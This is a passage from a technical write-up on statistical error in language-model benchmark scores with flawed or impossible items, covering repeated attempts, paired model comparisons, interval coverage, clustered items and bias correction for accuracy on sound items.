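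Ten attempts per item cut the standard error by two thirds on a fixed list, but only by a tenth under a random split. In the random case, the between-class term contributes 1.43 points, and only adding items reduces it, because repeated attempts use the same flawed items. With 5,000 runs, the standard error is 1.93 points for 500 items with ten attempts each and 0.68 points for 5,000 items with one attempt each.

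More attempts also don't bring the score closer to p, the model's accuracy on sound items. On the fixed list with K = 10, the 95% interval extends only 0.6 points to either side of a score near 64%, although p is 80%.

### Measuring the attempt term

An analyst cannot separate the attempt term from the rest with a single run. A model that always solves the same 320 of 500 items and a model that has a 64% chance of solving each item both produce a column of ones and zeros with about 320 ones. With K ≥ 2 attempts per item, the analyst can compute the variance of the results on each item (dividing by K−1) and average over the items.

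The UniCode appendix on flawed items covers repeated attempts only through pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts. Each item still scores 1 or 0, so the variance formulas keep their form and do not show the attempt term separately. The term can be estimated from results elsewhere in the paper. Zheng and colleagues report that o4-mini, at its medium setting, solved 66.1% of the problems within one attempt and 73.6% within two, so the first attempt fails and the second succeeds on 7.5% of problems. If the attempts are independent, the chance of this for an item with success rate x is (1−x)x, which is also the variance of one attempt. The attempt term is therefore about 0.075.

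The total variance per item is 0.661 × 0.339, or 0.224, and random variation between attempts at the same problem accounts for about a third of it. On UniCode's 492 problems, a single run has a standard error of about 1.2 points for the fixed list and 2.1 points for problems of this kind in general. Unlimited attempts at each problem would reduce the second figure only to about 1.7 points. We can't tell from these numbers how much of that remaining error comes from flawed problems.

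Coding agents have an attempt term of similar size. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran 12 combinations of model, supporting software and sampling settings ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The scores of identical runs had standard deviations between 0.7 and 1.8 points. Devstral-2 averaged 63.5% in one setup with a standard deviation of 1.1 points, where the i.i.d. formula gives 2.15. Both figures are close to those in the table's invented example.

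A standard deviation from ten runs is uncertain by about a quarter, so some of the range from 0.7 to 1.8 is probably due to chance. Comparing whole-run scores also wastes information. Wang simulated 100 items with five attempts each and found that estimating the variance from the five overall scores gave an estimate whose own variance was about 500 times that of the item-by-item estimate.

Two sets of questions with the same average score can differ in how much repeated attempts narrow the interval. NIST reports that a group of models averaged roughly 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about simple tables of data and one about the validity of logical arguments. The models answered each table question more consistently than each logic question, but their success rate varied more across the table questions. If the target is generalized accuracy, more attempts would therefore narrow the interval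 less for the table questions.

Miller advises against removing the attempt term by lowering the sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are. Suppose success rates on a true-or-false test are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero, the model gives its more likely answer every time, so each rate becomes 0 or 1. The attempt variance disappears, but the variance between questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4, and more attempts per question cannot reduce it.

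The temperature can also change the ability being measured. In one setup that Bjarnason and colleagues tried, the model DeepSWE-preview scored 31.4% at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0. Its scores still varied between runs at temperature 0, because the software and hardware that run a model are not fully deterministic.

### Ten attempts are not ten items

In the example, with ten results for each of 500 items, the i.i.d. formula with n = 5,000 gives a standard error of 0.68 points, which is wrong for every row of the table. It is about a third of the correct value for a random split and more than twice the correct value for a fixed list.

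Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, demonstrate the mistake with simulated data from 20 attempts at each of 20 tasks. Pooling all 400 results gave a standard error of 2.5 points, but the correct figure for the wider population of tasks was 7.3 points. As the number of attempts grew, the pooled figure kept shrinking while the correct one levelled off.

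Miller handles this by averaging the attempts at each item, then applying the usual standard error to the n averages. This includes all three terms and does not require knowing which items are flawed. In his example with evenly spread success rates, two attempts per item reduce the variance by a third, four by half, and unlimited attempts by two thirds. Impossible items lower this maximum reduction because they add variance between items but none between attempts. In the table's example, unlimited attempts remove only 21% of the random-split variance.

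Keller and colleagues obtained narrower intervals for generalized accuracy with generalized linear mixed models, which estimate each model's ability and each question's difficulty together. The gain depends on extra assumptions, commonly including that difficulties follow a bell curve. A cluster of impossible questions would probably violate that assumption, so the intervals call for some caution on a benchmark with many flawed questions.

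### Two models on the same items

Two models, A and B, are usually compared on the same list of items. Miller recommends subtracting their results item by item and computing the standard error of the differences. This paired analysis is more precise than treating the scores as independent, because the same questions tend to be hard for different models. Pairing reduces the variance of the difference in scores by 2Cov(x_A, x_B)/n, where the covariance measures how far the two models' success rates rise and fall together from item to item. If every result is a success rate without attempt noise, and the two models' rates have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance.

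Miller gives the reduction in this example as a third, but it should be a half. The two variances of 1/12 add up to 1/6, and subtracting twice the covariance of 1/24 leaves 1/12. The same slip affects his example of planning a benchmark, where detecting a 3-point difference 80% of the time should take about 730 questions, not the 969 he gives.

The three-part formula applies to the differences too. Let Δs be A's success rate minus B's on sound items, and Δf the same for flawed items. The between-class term becomes

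α(1−α)(Δs−Δf)²

The item term is now the variance of x_A − x_B within each class, which is small if the same items are hard for both models. The two models' attempt terms add, because random variation in one model's answers is independent of random variation in the other's.

If model A from the table is compared with a model B that passes 75% of sound items and, like A, fails every flawed one, then Δs is 0.05 and Δf is 0. The between-class term is 0.16 × 0.0025, or 0.0004, compared with 0.1024 for A alone. It is so small because an extra flawed item lowers both models' scores by almost the same amount.

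To complete the example, suppose B has an item variance of 0.12 on sound items and its success rates have a covariance of 0.10 with A's. The standard error of the difference is then 1.54 points with one attempt per item, compared with 3.07 points for an analysis that treats the scores as independent. More than half of the covariance that reduces the standard error comes from the flawed items that both models fail. Using a fixed rather than a random split changes the paired standard error by less than 0.01 points.

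Repeated attempts also help far more here, because pairing has already removed most of the variance that repetition can't reduce. Ten attempts by each model reduce the standard error of the difference from 1.54 to 0.73 points, but A's own standard error only from 2.15 to 1.93.

Measurements on real benchmarks show the same pattern. *Measuring all the noises of LLM evals* (2026), the website that accompanies Wang's paper, gives a typical standard error of 2.2 points for one model on SWE-bench Verified, which would fall to 1.8 with unlimited attempts. For the difference between two models, it would fall from 1.9 to 0.22. The second drop probably overstates the benefit of repeated attempts, since the data seem to come from training runs, where the models are closely related. But Wang found across many benchmarks that randomness in the answers usually adds more noise to a paired difference than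 the choice of questions does.

The distinction between a fixed list and a wider population also applies to differences between scores, and it is easy to overlook. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu used a benchmark of business tasks by Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) to compare a model before and after further training, with 20 attempts at each task. On the 104 booking tasks, the score rose from 53.4% to 62.7%, a gain of 9.3 points with a reported standard error of 1.1.

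The standard errors of the two scores, 3.3 and 3.5 points, imply attempt terms of about 0.14 and 0.11. With 20 attempts at each of 104 tasks, these terms alone produce an error of 1.1 points for the difference. The published figure therefore describes the gain on these particular tasks, although the paper's framework is mainly about a wider population. The error for booking tasks in general must be larger, because the gain varied between tasks. Scores changed significantly on 35 of the 104 tasks, while chance alone would produce about five such changes.

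### When one model passes the flawed items

Pairing works well in the example because both models fail the flawed items. If B instead passed 60% of them, perhaps because its training data included details of the expected answers, Δf would be −0.6. The between-class term would then be 0.16 × 0.65² = 0.0676, which is 169 times as large as before.

The ranking also reverses, because A still scores 64% but B now scores 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.6, or 72%. B leads by 8 points although A is 5 points better on the sound items. With one attempt per item, the standard error of the difference is 2.16 points under a random split, so B's lead is 3.7 standard errors and easily passes a significance test. That result correctly indicates that B would score higher on benchmarks made in this way, but it doesn't show whether B is better at the task.

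B overtakes A when the points it gains on flawed items exceed the points it loses on sound ones:

α(q_B − q_A) > (1−α)(p_A − p_B)

Here the right-hand side is 0.04, so B needs to pass only a little over 20% of the flawed items to make up its 5-point deficit. For the same deficit, a smaller flawed share raises that threshold, to about 78% at α = 0.06.

This case is constructed, but its elements are real. GPT‑5.2 solved 31 nearly impossible tasks that make up 6.2% of SWE-bench Verified. A model that solved none of them would need to score several percentage points higher on the remaining tasks to match GPT‑5.2's overall accuracy.

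The standard error of a difference also doesn't account for the luck that helps put a model at the top of a leaderboard. In their main analysis of 173 models on SWE-bench Verified, Xu and colleagues estimate that this luck inflates the scores of the two tied leaders by 0.90 points. The top score on that leaderboard rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than the estimated inflation. Xu and colleagues correct for luck in the sampling of tasks, so their method would not identify a leader that owes its position to flawed items.

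## When the i.i.d. interval is conservative and when it is too narrow

Zheng and colleagues write in the UniCode appendix that using the i.i.d. variance "is conservative when the split is fixed". Whether an interval is conservative depends on its coverage, but the algebra behind this remark concerns only the variance. A larger variance gives a wider interval, which contains its target more often, but this leads to coverage of at least 95% only if the score is roughly normally distributed and the results on different items are independent within each class. The target must also be the expected score μ, since bias can keep the interval away from p.

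### From standard errors to coverage

Let r be the i.i.d. standard error divided by the true one. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 i.i.d. standard errors to either side of the score, which is 1.96r true standard errors. It contains μ whenever the score falls within that distance of μ. If the score is normally distributed, this happens with probability

coverage = 2Φ(1.96r) − 1

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below the point z standard deviations above its mean. When r is 1, as under a random split, the coverage is 95%.

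In the appendix's example, with 6% flawed items, r is 1.015 under a fixed split and the coverage is 95.3%, practically the same as the nominal 95%. With 30% impossible items and a model that passes 90% of the sound ones, r is 1.92 and the coverage is 99.98%. The interval then misses μ about once in 6,000 repetitions instead of once in 20, but it is almost twice as wide as it needs to be.

Coverage falls quickly when r is below 1. It is 92% at r = 0.9, 88% at r = 0.8 and 67% at r = 0.5. At r = 0.5 the interval is therefore wrong a third of the time, whereas a standard error that is 50% too large only makes the interval wider than necessary.

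### Small benchmarks and near-perfect scores

The normal approximation rests on the central limit theorem (CLT). Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't use the CLT in LLM evals*, tested it on small simulated benchmarks. They drew 100 true success rates evenly from 0 to 1, simulated 200 sets of results for each rate at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items), and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. On the smaller sets, both the i.i.d. interval, which statisticians call the Wald interval, and bootstrap intervals fell well short of their stated coverage.

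If a model gets every item right, μ̂(1−μ̂) is zero, so the interval shrinks to the single point 100%. If it scores slightly lower, the interval extends above 100%. On a 20-item test, this happens with 17 to 19 right answers. Bowyer and colleagues plotted intervals for six models on a real 20-question test of tool use, and three of the intervals had one of these faults.

A model with a 95% chance of passing each item on a 20-item benchmark gets all 20 right 36% of the time. When it does, the interval excludes the true accuracy of 95%, so the interval's coverage is only 64%.

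A benchmark of 500 items can have the same problem, because the approximation depends on the numbers of successes and failures, not only on the total number of items. If the true rate is 99%, the model fails five items on average. Scores with only one or two failures give intervals that are too narrow and too close to 100%, so overall coverage is about 87%.

The Wilson interval mostly avoids this by computing the standard error differently. The Wald interval uses the observed score for the standard error. The Wilson interval instead tries every possible true rate x, computes the standard error that x would produce, and keeps x if the observed score lies within 1.96 of those standard errors:

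|μ̂ − x| ≤ z√(x(1−x)/n), with z = 1.96

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic in x, and its two solutions are the ends of the interval:

[μ̂ + z²/(2n) ± z√(μ̂(1−μ̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

The center of this interval is a little closer to 50% than the observed score, and its width is never zero. For 20 right answers out of 20, it runs from 83.9% to 100%. For 391 out of 500, it runs from 74.4% to 81.6%, nearly the same as the Wald interval of 74.6% to 81.8%.

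The Clopper–Pearson interval avoids the normal approximation. Its lower end is the true rate at which a score at least as high as the observed one would have a probability of 2.5%. Its upper end is the true rate at which a score at least as low as the observed one would have a probability of 2.5%. For 20 out of 20, the interval runs from 83.2% to 100%.

If every item has the same chance of success and the results are independent, the Clopper–Pearson interval has at least 95% coverage for any number of items and any true rate, but this guarantee makes it somewhat wider. The Wilson interval is approximate, so its coverage can fall somewhat below 95%. In the 20-item example with a true rate of 95%, the coverage is 92% for Wilson and 98% for Clopper–Pearson.

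Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or a simple Bayesian interval because they consider Clopper–Pearson wider than necessary. Zheng and colleagues recommend Wilson or the similar Agresti–Coull interval for small n, although their main formula is Wald.

The problem is worst when an analyst wants a separate interval for each task. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that operate mobile apps. The agents failed every attempt at about 68% of the task configurations and passed every attempt at the other 32%. In simulations based on these results, with three attempts per configuration, the Wald interval contained the true success rate only 25% of the time, while the Wilson interval contained it about 95% of the time.

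### What Hoeffding's theorem guarantees

An i.i.d. standard error larger than the true one does not prevent these failures. Suppose a benchmark always has 18 sound items and 2 flawed ones, and a model always passes the sound items and passes each flawed one half the time. The expected score is 95%. The i.i.d. standard error is 4.9 points and the true one is 3.5, so their ratio r is 1.38, and the normal formula gives 99.3% coverage.

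But a quarter of the time the model passes both flawed items and scores 20 out of 20, and the interval then contains only 100%. The actual coverage is therefore 75%. The interval is not conservative, even though the split is fixed and the i.i.d. variance is too large, as in the appendix.

The fixed split does help, since a random split with the same expected score would give 64%. A theorem in Hoeffding's 1956 paper, *On the Distribution of the Number of Successes in Independent Trials*, explains this improvement. It concerns n independent trials whose chances of success may differ but have a given average μ. For any whole numbers b and c with b ≤ nμ ≤ c, the probability that the number of successes lies between b and c, inclusive, is smallest when every trial has the same chance μ.

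This follows from the bound on low scores in the section on variance. The bound applies to counts below b and, with successes and failures exchanged, to counts above c. The binomial distribution therefore puts the most probability outside the range, and so the least inside it.

The Wald, Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals each contain μ for every count of correct answers from some b to some c, inclusive, so the coverage is the probability that the model's count falls in that range. If b ≤ nμ ≤ c, the theorem implies that a fixed split gives at least as much coverage as a random split with the same μ. In the 20-item example, the Wald interval contains 95% when the model gets 16 to 19 items right. The expected count of 19 is in that range, so the theorem applies.

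The theorem compares two coverages, so it guarantees at least 95% coverage only for a method that already has it in the binomial case. Clopper–Pearson does, so it is conservative for μ under a fixed split with any number of items. (The run can stop short of nμ only if the expected number of successes or of failures is below about 0.03, and coverage is then above 97% anyway because any count other than the extreme one is so rare.) The Wald and Wilson intervals have no such guarantee. A fixed split can improve their coverage, but their coverage may still be below 95%.

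The guarantee also covers a fixed list of items on which a model's success rate varies from item to item, if the target is the average rate over that list. It requires independent results, with the same set of success rates in every repetition. Shared defects violate this condition.

### Items that share a defect

Suppose 30 of 500 problems come from one template that doesn't specify whether to count positions from zero or one. A model passes all 30 if it guesses the intended convention and fails all 30 otherwise. If each outcome has probability 0.5 and the model passes each of the other 470 items independently with probability 0.8, its expected score is 78.2%, the same as in the appendix's example.

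A single guess decides all 30 items and moves the score by 6 points, so their contribution to the score has a standard deviation of 3.0 points. If the model guessed separately on each item, that standard deviation would be only 0.55 points. The sound items' contribution has a standard deviation of 1.73 points, so the true standard error is 3.47 points, while the i.i.d. formula still gives about 1.85. The nominal 95% interval therefore contains μ just under 64% of the time.

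The normal formula with r = 0.53 would give 70% coverage, which is too high because the scores cluster around 75.2% and 81.2%, depending on the guess, and fewer fall near 78.2% than under a normal distribution. The number of flawed items is the same in every repetition, so a fixed split doesn't prevent the problem.

With a fixed split, a much smaller group of flawed items that pass or fail together can make the i.i.d. interval too narrow. The i.i.d. formula overstates the variance of the number of correct answers by nα(1−α)(p−q)², about 2.5 in the appendix's example. A group of m such items adds m(m−1)q(1−q) to the true variance. With q = 0.5, four items add 3.0, which makes the interval slightly too narrow, and ten reduce its coverage to about 92%.

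If the model always fails the flawed items, q(1−q) is zero, so a shared defect adds no randomness to the answers. The defect can still make the number of flawed items vary more between versions of the benchmark. D'Oro and colleagues report that eight shopping tasks in MobileWorld, a benchmark of 201 phone tasks, failed in every run of every model, apparently because of one broken callback in the shopping app. If the developers repaired it, all eight would become passable at once.

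The effect on coverage depends on how much a flaw lowers the model's chance of answering an item correctly. Suppose a generator writes problems in families of five, and each family is either entirely sound or entirely flawed. The variance of the number of flawed items is then five times what it would be under a random split. With 30% impossible items and p = 0.90, the i.i.d. interval's coverage is only 68%. With the appendix's milder values, coverage is still 94%.

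Survey statisticians deal with such groups, or clusters, by adding the correlations between their members to the variance. Miller recommends the same for benchmarks:

clustered variance = i.i.d. variance + (1/n²) × Σ (s_i − μ̂)(s_j − μ̂)

Here s_i is the score on item i, and the sum includes every ordered pair of different items in the same cluster. If two items in a cluster tend to be above or below average together, the product of their deviations from the mean is usually positive and the standard error grows. If they are unrelated, the products tend to cancel.

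The clustered standard error was 3.05 times the i.i.d. one on DROP, a reading test; 1.88 times on MGSM, which translates the same mathematics questions into several languages; and 1.10 times on RACE-H, another reading test. Miller doesn't convert these ratios into coverage, but if the clustered figures are right, a nominal 95% i.i.d. interval would have about 48% coverage on DROP, 70% on MGSM and between 92% and 93% on RACE-H.

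An analyst can use the clustered formula only after identifying the clusters. Items that share a passage are easy to group, but items that share a defect usually can't be grouped until someone finds the defect. The formula also needs a reasonable number of clusters. Suppose the analyst correctly labels the 30 linked items in the example and treats each remaining item as its own cluster. The formula then gives a standard error of about 2.1 points if the model guesses right and 4.8 points if it guesses wrong, while the true value is 3.47. Coverage improves only to about 85%, because a single guess gives very little information about how much guesses vary.

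Bowyer and colleagues found the same weakness in simulations with five questions per cluster. Miller's clustered intervals also fell short of their stated coverage when there were few clusters. A Bayesian model of the clusters had the right coverage at every size, but it had an advantage because its structure matched the process that generated the data.

Benchmarks can also have several levels of grouping. In the mobile-app study, each app had several scenarios, each scenario had several configurations, and the agent attempted each configuration several times. D'Oro and colleagues simulated data with this structure and compared bootstrap intervals for the overall score. Resampling only the attempts gave 17% coverage. Resampling configurations as well raised it to 56%, and adding scenarios raised it to 95%. They did not resample the apps because they regarded the apps as a chosen set that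 would be the same in any repetition. The apps are therefore comparable to the classes in a fixed split.

### Coverage on real scores

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured coverage by repeatedly drawing small benchmarks from larger pools of real results. The target was the model's score on the whole pool, which Qiu could calculate directly.

The main experiment used GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems built from templates with changeable names and numbers. A small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, attempted each problem 16 times, and Qiu used the average as the problem's score. Every draw had 100 problems and the same mix of difficulty levels, but the number of templates varied from 100 to 10.

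The next table shows results from 1,000 draws of each kind. The i.i.d. intervals were about 13.6 points wide in every case. Dividing half that width by the measured standard deviation gives 1.96r for the normal formula, and the third column shows the coverage the formula predicts. The last column is for a bootstrap that resamples whole templates.

| Templates × problems per template | Standard deviation of score (points) | Predicted i.i.d. coverage | Measured i.i.d. coverage | Measured template-bootstrap coverage |
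|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.65 | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.88 | 92% | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.62 | 70% | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.24 | 54% | 51% | 85% |

The formula predicts the measured coverage well, even where the interval is badly wrong. With only ten templates, the i.i.d. interval misses the pool score about half the time. This happens because templates explain about three quarters of the variance in this model's success rates, so nine more problems from the same template add little information.

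An analyst can widen the i.i.d. interval using a correlation estimated from other data. If ρ is the correlation between two problems from the same source, and each source supplies V problems, the standard error is √(1 + (V−1)ρ) times the i.i.d. value. Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74 from separate questions, which gives a factor of 2.77 for ten problems per template. Intervals widened this way had coverage between 93% and 98% on the draws with fewer than 100 templates. The template bootstrap did worse with ten templates because it estimated the differences between templates from those ten alone.

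The second experiment is closer to the question of fixed and random splits. Qiu grouped the 500 mathematics problems in MATH-500 into 35 cells by subject and difficulty level. When each draw took all the problems from 12 of the cells, the mix of subjects and levels changed from draw to draw, and the i.i.d. interval had 58% coverage. When every draw had the same mix, coverage was 99%. Holding a benchmark's composition constant can therefore turn an interval that is far too narrow into one that is wider than necessary.

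Coverage exceeds 95% partly because of the fixed mix and partly because Qiu drew from finite pools without replacement, which reduces the variance by the finite population correction. For a random sample of half a pool, with little random variation between attempts, this correction alone would raise coverage from 95% to over 99%.

On GSM-Symbolic this effect was large. With 100 templates, each draw used 30 of the 50 templates available at one of the difficulty levels. Qiu predicted that the standard deviation with ten templates would be 2.77 times that with 100 if the supply of templates were unlimited, and 3.49 times for the actual pools. The measured ratio was 3.52. Most of the gap between the two predictions comes from the 100-template draws, whose standard deviation is about a fifth smaller than it would be with an unlimited supply. This reduction is enough to explain most of the rise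 from 95% to 99% in the first row of the table. The paper has no similar breakdown for MATH-500, so the 99% figure there doesn't isolate the effect of a fixed mix.

The 58% also needs care because it comes from drawing whole cells, which is closer to a generator that produces whole batches of flawed problems than to a random split.

On SWE-bench Verified, where the sources are code repositories, grouping matters much less. In Qiu's analysis of public results from 129 systems, differences between repositories accounted for only 3.4% of the variance in a typical system's results. Fixing the repository mix would therefore reduce the standard error by less than 2%, and the i.i.d. interval would have about 95.4% coverage. Drawing 40 tasks from a single repository, however, lowered the interval's coverage to 83%, and a bootstrap that resampled repositories had zero coverage because it had only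 one repository to resample.

Xu and colleagues found similarly small effects on their corrections for luck at the top of a leaderboard. Holding the repository mix roughly fixed changed the correction by at most 0.27 points across five versions of SWE-bench. The largest change was on the multilingual version, where the correction fell from 1.50 to 1.23 points. These corrections can't be converted into standard errors or coverage.

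Xu and colleagues also tried moving all tasks from the same repository up or down together. On SWE-bench Verified, this hardly changed the correction, but the number of models in the leading group fell from 13 to 4. On a telecom customer-service test, the same kind of grouping raised the correction from 0.18 to 1.05 points. That test has only three groups of tasks, and they treat the result as a warning about sensitivity, not as a reliable estimate.

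None of these studies separates sound items from flawed ones, so they don't measure the coverage of the i.i.d. interval under a fixed or random split of the two. They do show that the coverage formula works on real scores and that grouping can have a large effect or almost none. The small effect of repositories is weak evidence about flaws, because a model's success rate can differ far more between sound and impossible tasks than between two repositories. A direct test would need a large pool in which every item is reliably labeled as sound or flawed, such as the reviewed questions of Humanity's Last Exam. Researchers could then draw many small benchmarks from the pool, first with a fixed number of flawed questions and then with a random number, and count how often each set of intervals contained the pool score.

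## From the score to accuracy on the sound items

Even an interval with perfect coverage of μ can miss p, the model's accuracy on sound items. Subtracting p from μ = (1−α)p + αq leaves

μ − p = α(q − p)

This difference is the bias of the score as an estimate of p. It is negative if the model does worse on flawed items than on sound ones, and positive if lenient tests let it do better. Its size can't exceed α, because p and q both lie between 0 and 1. It reaches α only if the model passes every item of one kind and fails every item of the other.

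The formula does not include the number of items, so the bias in the UniCode appendix's example (α = 0.06, p = 0.80, q = 0.50) stays at −1.8 points however large the benchmark is. If 30% of the items are impossible and a model passes 90% of the sound ones, its expected score is 63%. A 95% interval from 500 items extends about 4 points on either side of the score, so it has practically no chance of containing 90%.

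### The total error bound

Zheng and colleagues add the bias and the sampling error to get a bound on the distance between the score and p, which they say holds with high probability:

|μ̂ − p| ≤ α|q − p| + 1.96√(μ(1−μ)/n)

The next table reproduces their figures for the example, in percentage points. The last column is added here for an analyst who knows α but not p or q, and so must allow for a bias of up to 6 points.

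| Items | Bias | 1.96 standard errors | Total error bound | Bound if only α is known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.8 | 3.57 | 5.4 | 9.6 |
| 5,000 | 1.8 | 1.13 | 2.9 | 7.1 |
| 10,000 | 1.8 | 0.80 | 2.6 | 6.8 |

The totals are correct to one decimal place, although they use the fixed-split standard error and the formula has the random-split one. Doubling the benchmark from 5,000 to 10,000 items gains only 0.3 points.

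The bound is a little looser than it needs to be. The scores center 1.8 points below p, so with 500 items a score differs from p by more than the bound only if it is more than 1.96 standard errors below μ or almost 4 above it. This happens about 2.5% of the time, and a bound of 4.8 points would be enough for 95% coverage.

A bigger weakness is that the bound treats upward and downward bias alike. An analyst who knows α and q also knows which way the bias goes and can remove it.

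### The corrected estimate

Solving the formula for μ for p, and putting the observed score in place of μ, gives

p̃ = (μ̂ − αq) / (1−α)

The subtraction removes the points the model probably earned on flawed items, and the division expresses the rest as a share of the sound items. For a score of 78.2%, the estimate is (0.782 − 0.03)/0.94, or 80%. The estimate is right on average if α and q are the true values.

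Applying the same calculation to both endpoints of an interval for μ gives an interval for p. A higher μ always means a higher p, so the new interval contains p exactly when the old one contains μ, and the two have the same coverage. This works for any of the intervals for μ in the previous section. With 500 items, the i.i.d. interval for μ from 74.6% to 81.8% becomes an interval for p from 76.1% to 83.9%.

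Dividing by 1−α widens the interval, so its half-width is 3.85 points, compared with 3.62 for the interval for μ. Zheng and colleagues write that the correction "both removes the bias and shrinks the CI", but it widens the CI for any α above zero. They may have meant the total error bound. The margin of error does fall in that comparison, from 5.4 to 3.8 points with 500 items and from 2.6 to 0.8 with 10,000.

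The correction removes bias but increases variance, so it can make the estimate worse on a very small benchmark. With 500 items, it reduces the root-mean-square error (which combines bias and variance) from 2.6 to 1.9 points. With fewer than about 70 items, the uncorrected score would be a better estimate of p by this measure.

### Correcting the score or deleting the flawed items

The standard error of the corrected estimate is the standard error of the score divided by 1−α. Written out, its variance under a random split has three parts:

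p(1−p) / [(1−α)n] + αq(1−q) / [(1−α)²n] + α(p−q)² / [(1−α)n]

The first part comes from the results on sound items and the second from the results on flawed items. The third is the between-class term, which a fixed split removes.

If the analyst knows which items are flawed, deleting them leaves only the first part, so deletion is always at least as precise as correction. It also needs no value for q. The table compares the standard errors of the options, in percentage points, for 500 items.

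| α | p | q | Bias of the raw score | Corrected, fixed split | Corrected, random split | Flawed items deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 0.80 | 0.50 | −1.8 | 1.93 | 1.96 | 1.85 |
| 0.30 | 0.90 | 0 | −27.0 | 1.60 | 3.08 | 1.60 |
| 0.10 | 0.98 | 0 | −9.8 | 0.66 | 1.60 | 0.66 |

In the appendix's example, identifying the 30 flawed items would reduce the standard error by about a tenth of a point at most, which hardly seems worth the trouble if α and q really are known. In the other two rows, where the model fails every flawed item, correction has exactly the same standard error as deletion under a fixed split, but one about twice as large or more under a random split.

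The long-run share of flawed items, α, may differ from the share on the list at hand. If the list has 37 flawed items instead of the expected 30, a score of 78.2% corresponds to 80.5% on the sound items, but the correction with α = 0.06 gives 80.0%. An analyst who knows the number of flawed items on the list can use the actual share in the formula, which removes the third part of the variance even if a generator produced the flaws at random.

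Deletion can introduce its own bias if the choice of items to review depends on the model's results. If reviewers in the example looked only at items the model failed, they would delete 15 of the 30 flawed items and keep the 15 that the model passed. The score on the remaining items would be 391 out of 485, or 80.6%, which is too high. The UniCode team looked for invalid problems among those that every model had failed, so its filter could have a similar but small effect.

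Deleting flawed items can also change the mix of topics. Suppose half of a benchmark is easy and free of flaws, and the model passes 90% of it. The other half is hard, 40% of its items are impossible, and the model passes 50% of the sound ones. After the impossible items are deleted, the easy half makes up five eighths of the benchmark, so the model's accuracy is 75%. It would be 70% if both halves were weighted equally.

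Zheng and colleagues recommend correcting the score for each tag separately and then averaging with the original weights, which gives the 70%. A single correction with α = 0.20 gives the 75%. Both numbers are legitimate, but they are estimates of different quantities, and this difference is not mentioned in the appendix.

### The same correction in medicine

Epidemiologists have used this correction for decades. A screening test misses some people who have a disease and gives positive results for some who don't. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed that the share of positive results is therefore a bad estimate of how common the disease is, and gave the adjustment:

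prevalence = (share positive + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the chance that a person with the disease tests positive, and specificity is the chance that a person without it tests negative.

For a benchmark, having the disease corresponds to the model being able to solve a sound version of the problem, and a positive test corresponds to a recorded success. Suppose flaws affect problems regardless of whether the model could solve them, and the model passes a flawed item with probability q in either case. Then the sensitivity, which is the probability of a recorded success on a problem the model could solve, is 1−α+αq. The specificity, which is the probability of a recorded failure on a problem it could not solve, is 1−αq. With these values, Rogan and Gladen's formula gives the corrected estimate (μ̂ − αq)/(1−α). In the appendix's example, the benchmark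 has a sensitivity and a specificity of 97%.

The denominator of the medical formula is Youden's J, a common measure of test quality. For a benchmark, J equals 1−α, the share of sound items. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when J is small. This is not a concern when 6% of the items are flawed, but when 50% are flawed, the correction doubles the width of the interval.

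The formula has recently come into use for evaluations in which one language model judges another's answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a judge that accepts 30% of incorrect answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. This judge overstates a model's accuracy if the true value is below 75% and understates it if the true value is higher. A benchmark with α = 0.40 and q = 0.75 would have the same effect, since the bias α(q − p) changes sign where p equals q.

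### When α and q are estimates

In medicine the error rates usually come from a separate validation study, and they can be the main source of uncertainty. In *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) worked through a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV. The corrected estimate was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. The standard error would have been 1.6 points if the error rates had been known exactly. About four fifths of the variance came from uncertainty in the specificity, because the validation study had only 32 people without HIV.

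For a benchmark, if the score and the estimates of α and q are independent, the variance of the corrected estimate is approximately

[Var(μ̂) + (p−q)² Var(α̂) + α² Var(q̂)] / (1−α)²

Suppose that in the appendix's example the standard errors are 2 points for the estimate of α and 10 points for the estimate of q. With 500 items, the standard error of the corrected estimate then rises from 1.96 to 2.16 points. The increase is modest because errors in q have little effect when few items are flawed. Errors in α would matter more if the model failed all the flawed items, because p − q would be larger.

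The normal approximation can be poor when a validation sample is small. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* is among the works that criticize Rogan and Gladen's own interval for this reason. Lee and colleagues reduce the problem by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each group in the validation sample, much as the Agresti–Coull interval does for a score.

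A value of q measured on one model may also be wrong for another. If two models share the same q, the correction divides both the difference between their scores and its standard error by 1−α, so the significance of the difference does not change. If their q values differ, each model needs its own. In the earlier example with a fifth of the items flawed, model B led model A by 72% to 64% only because it passed 60% of the flawed items and A passed none. Correcting each score with the model's own q gives 80% for A and 75% for B, so A is more accurate on the sound items.

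Some combinations of α and q are impossible given the score. With α = 0.30 and q = 0, for example, a score of 78.2% gives a corrected accuracy of 112%. Edwards and colleagues advise against using such combinations in a sensitivity analysis, because either the assumed values are wrong or they come from a population too different from the one in the study. If no model can pass the flawed items, a score near 78.2% on a large benchmark means at most about 22% of the items are flawed.

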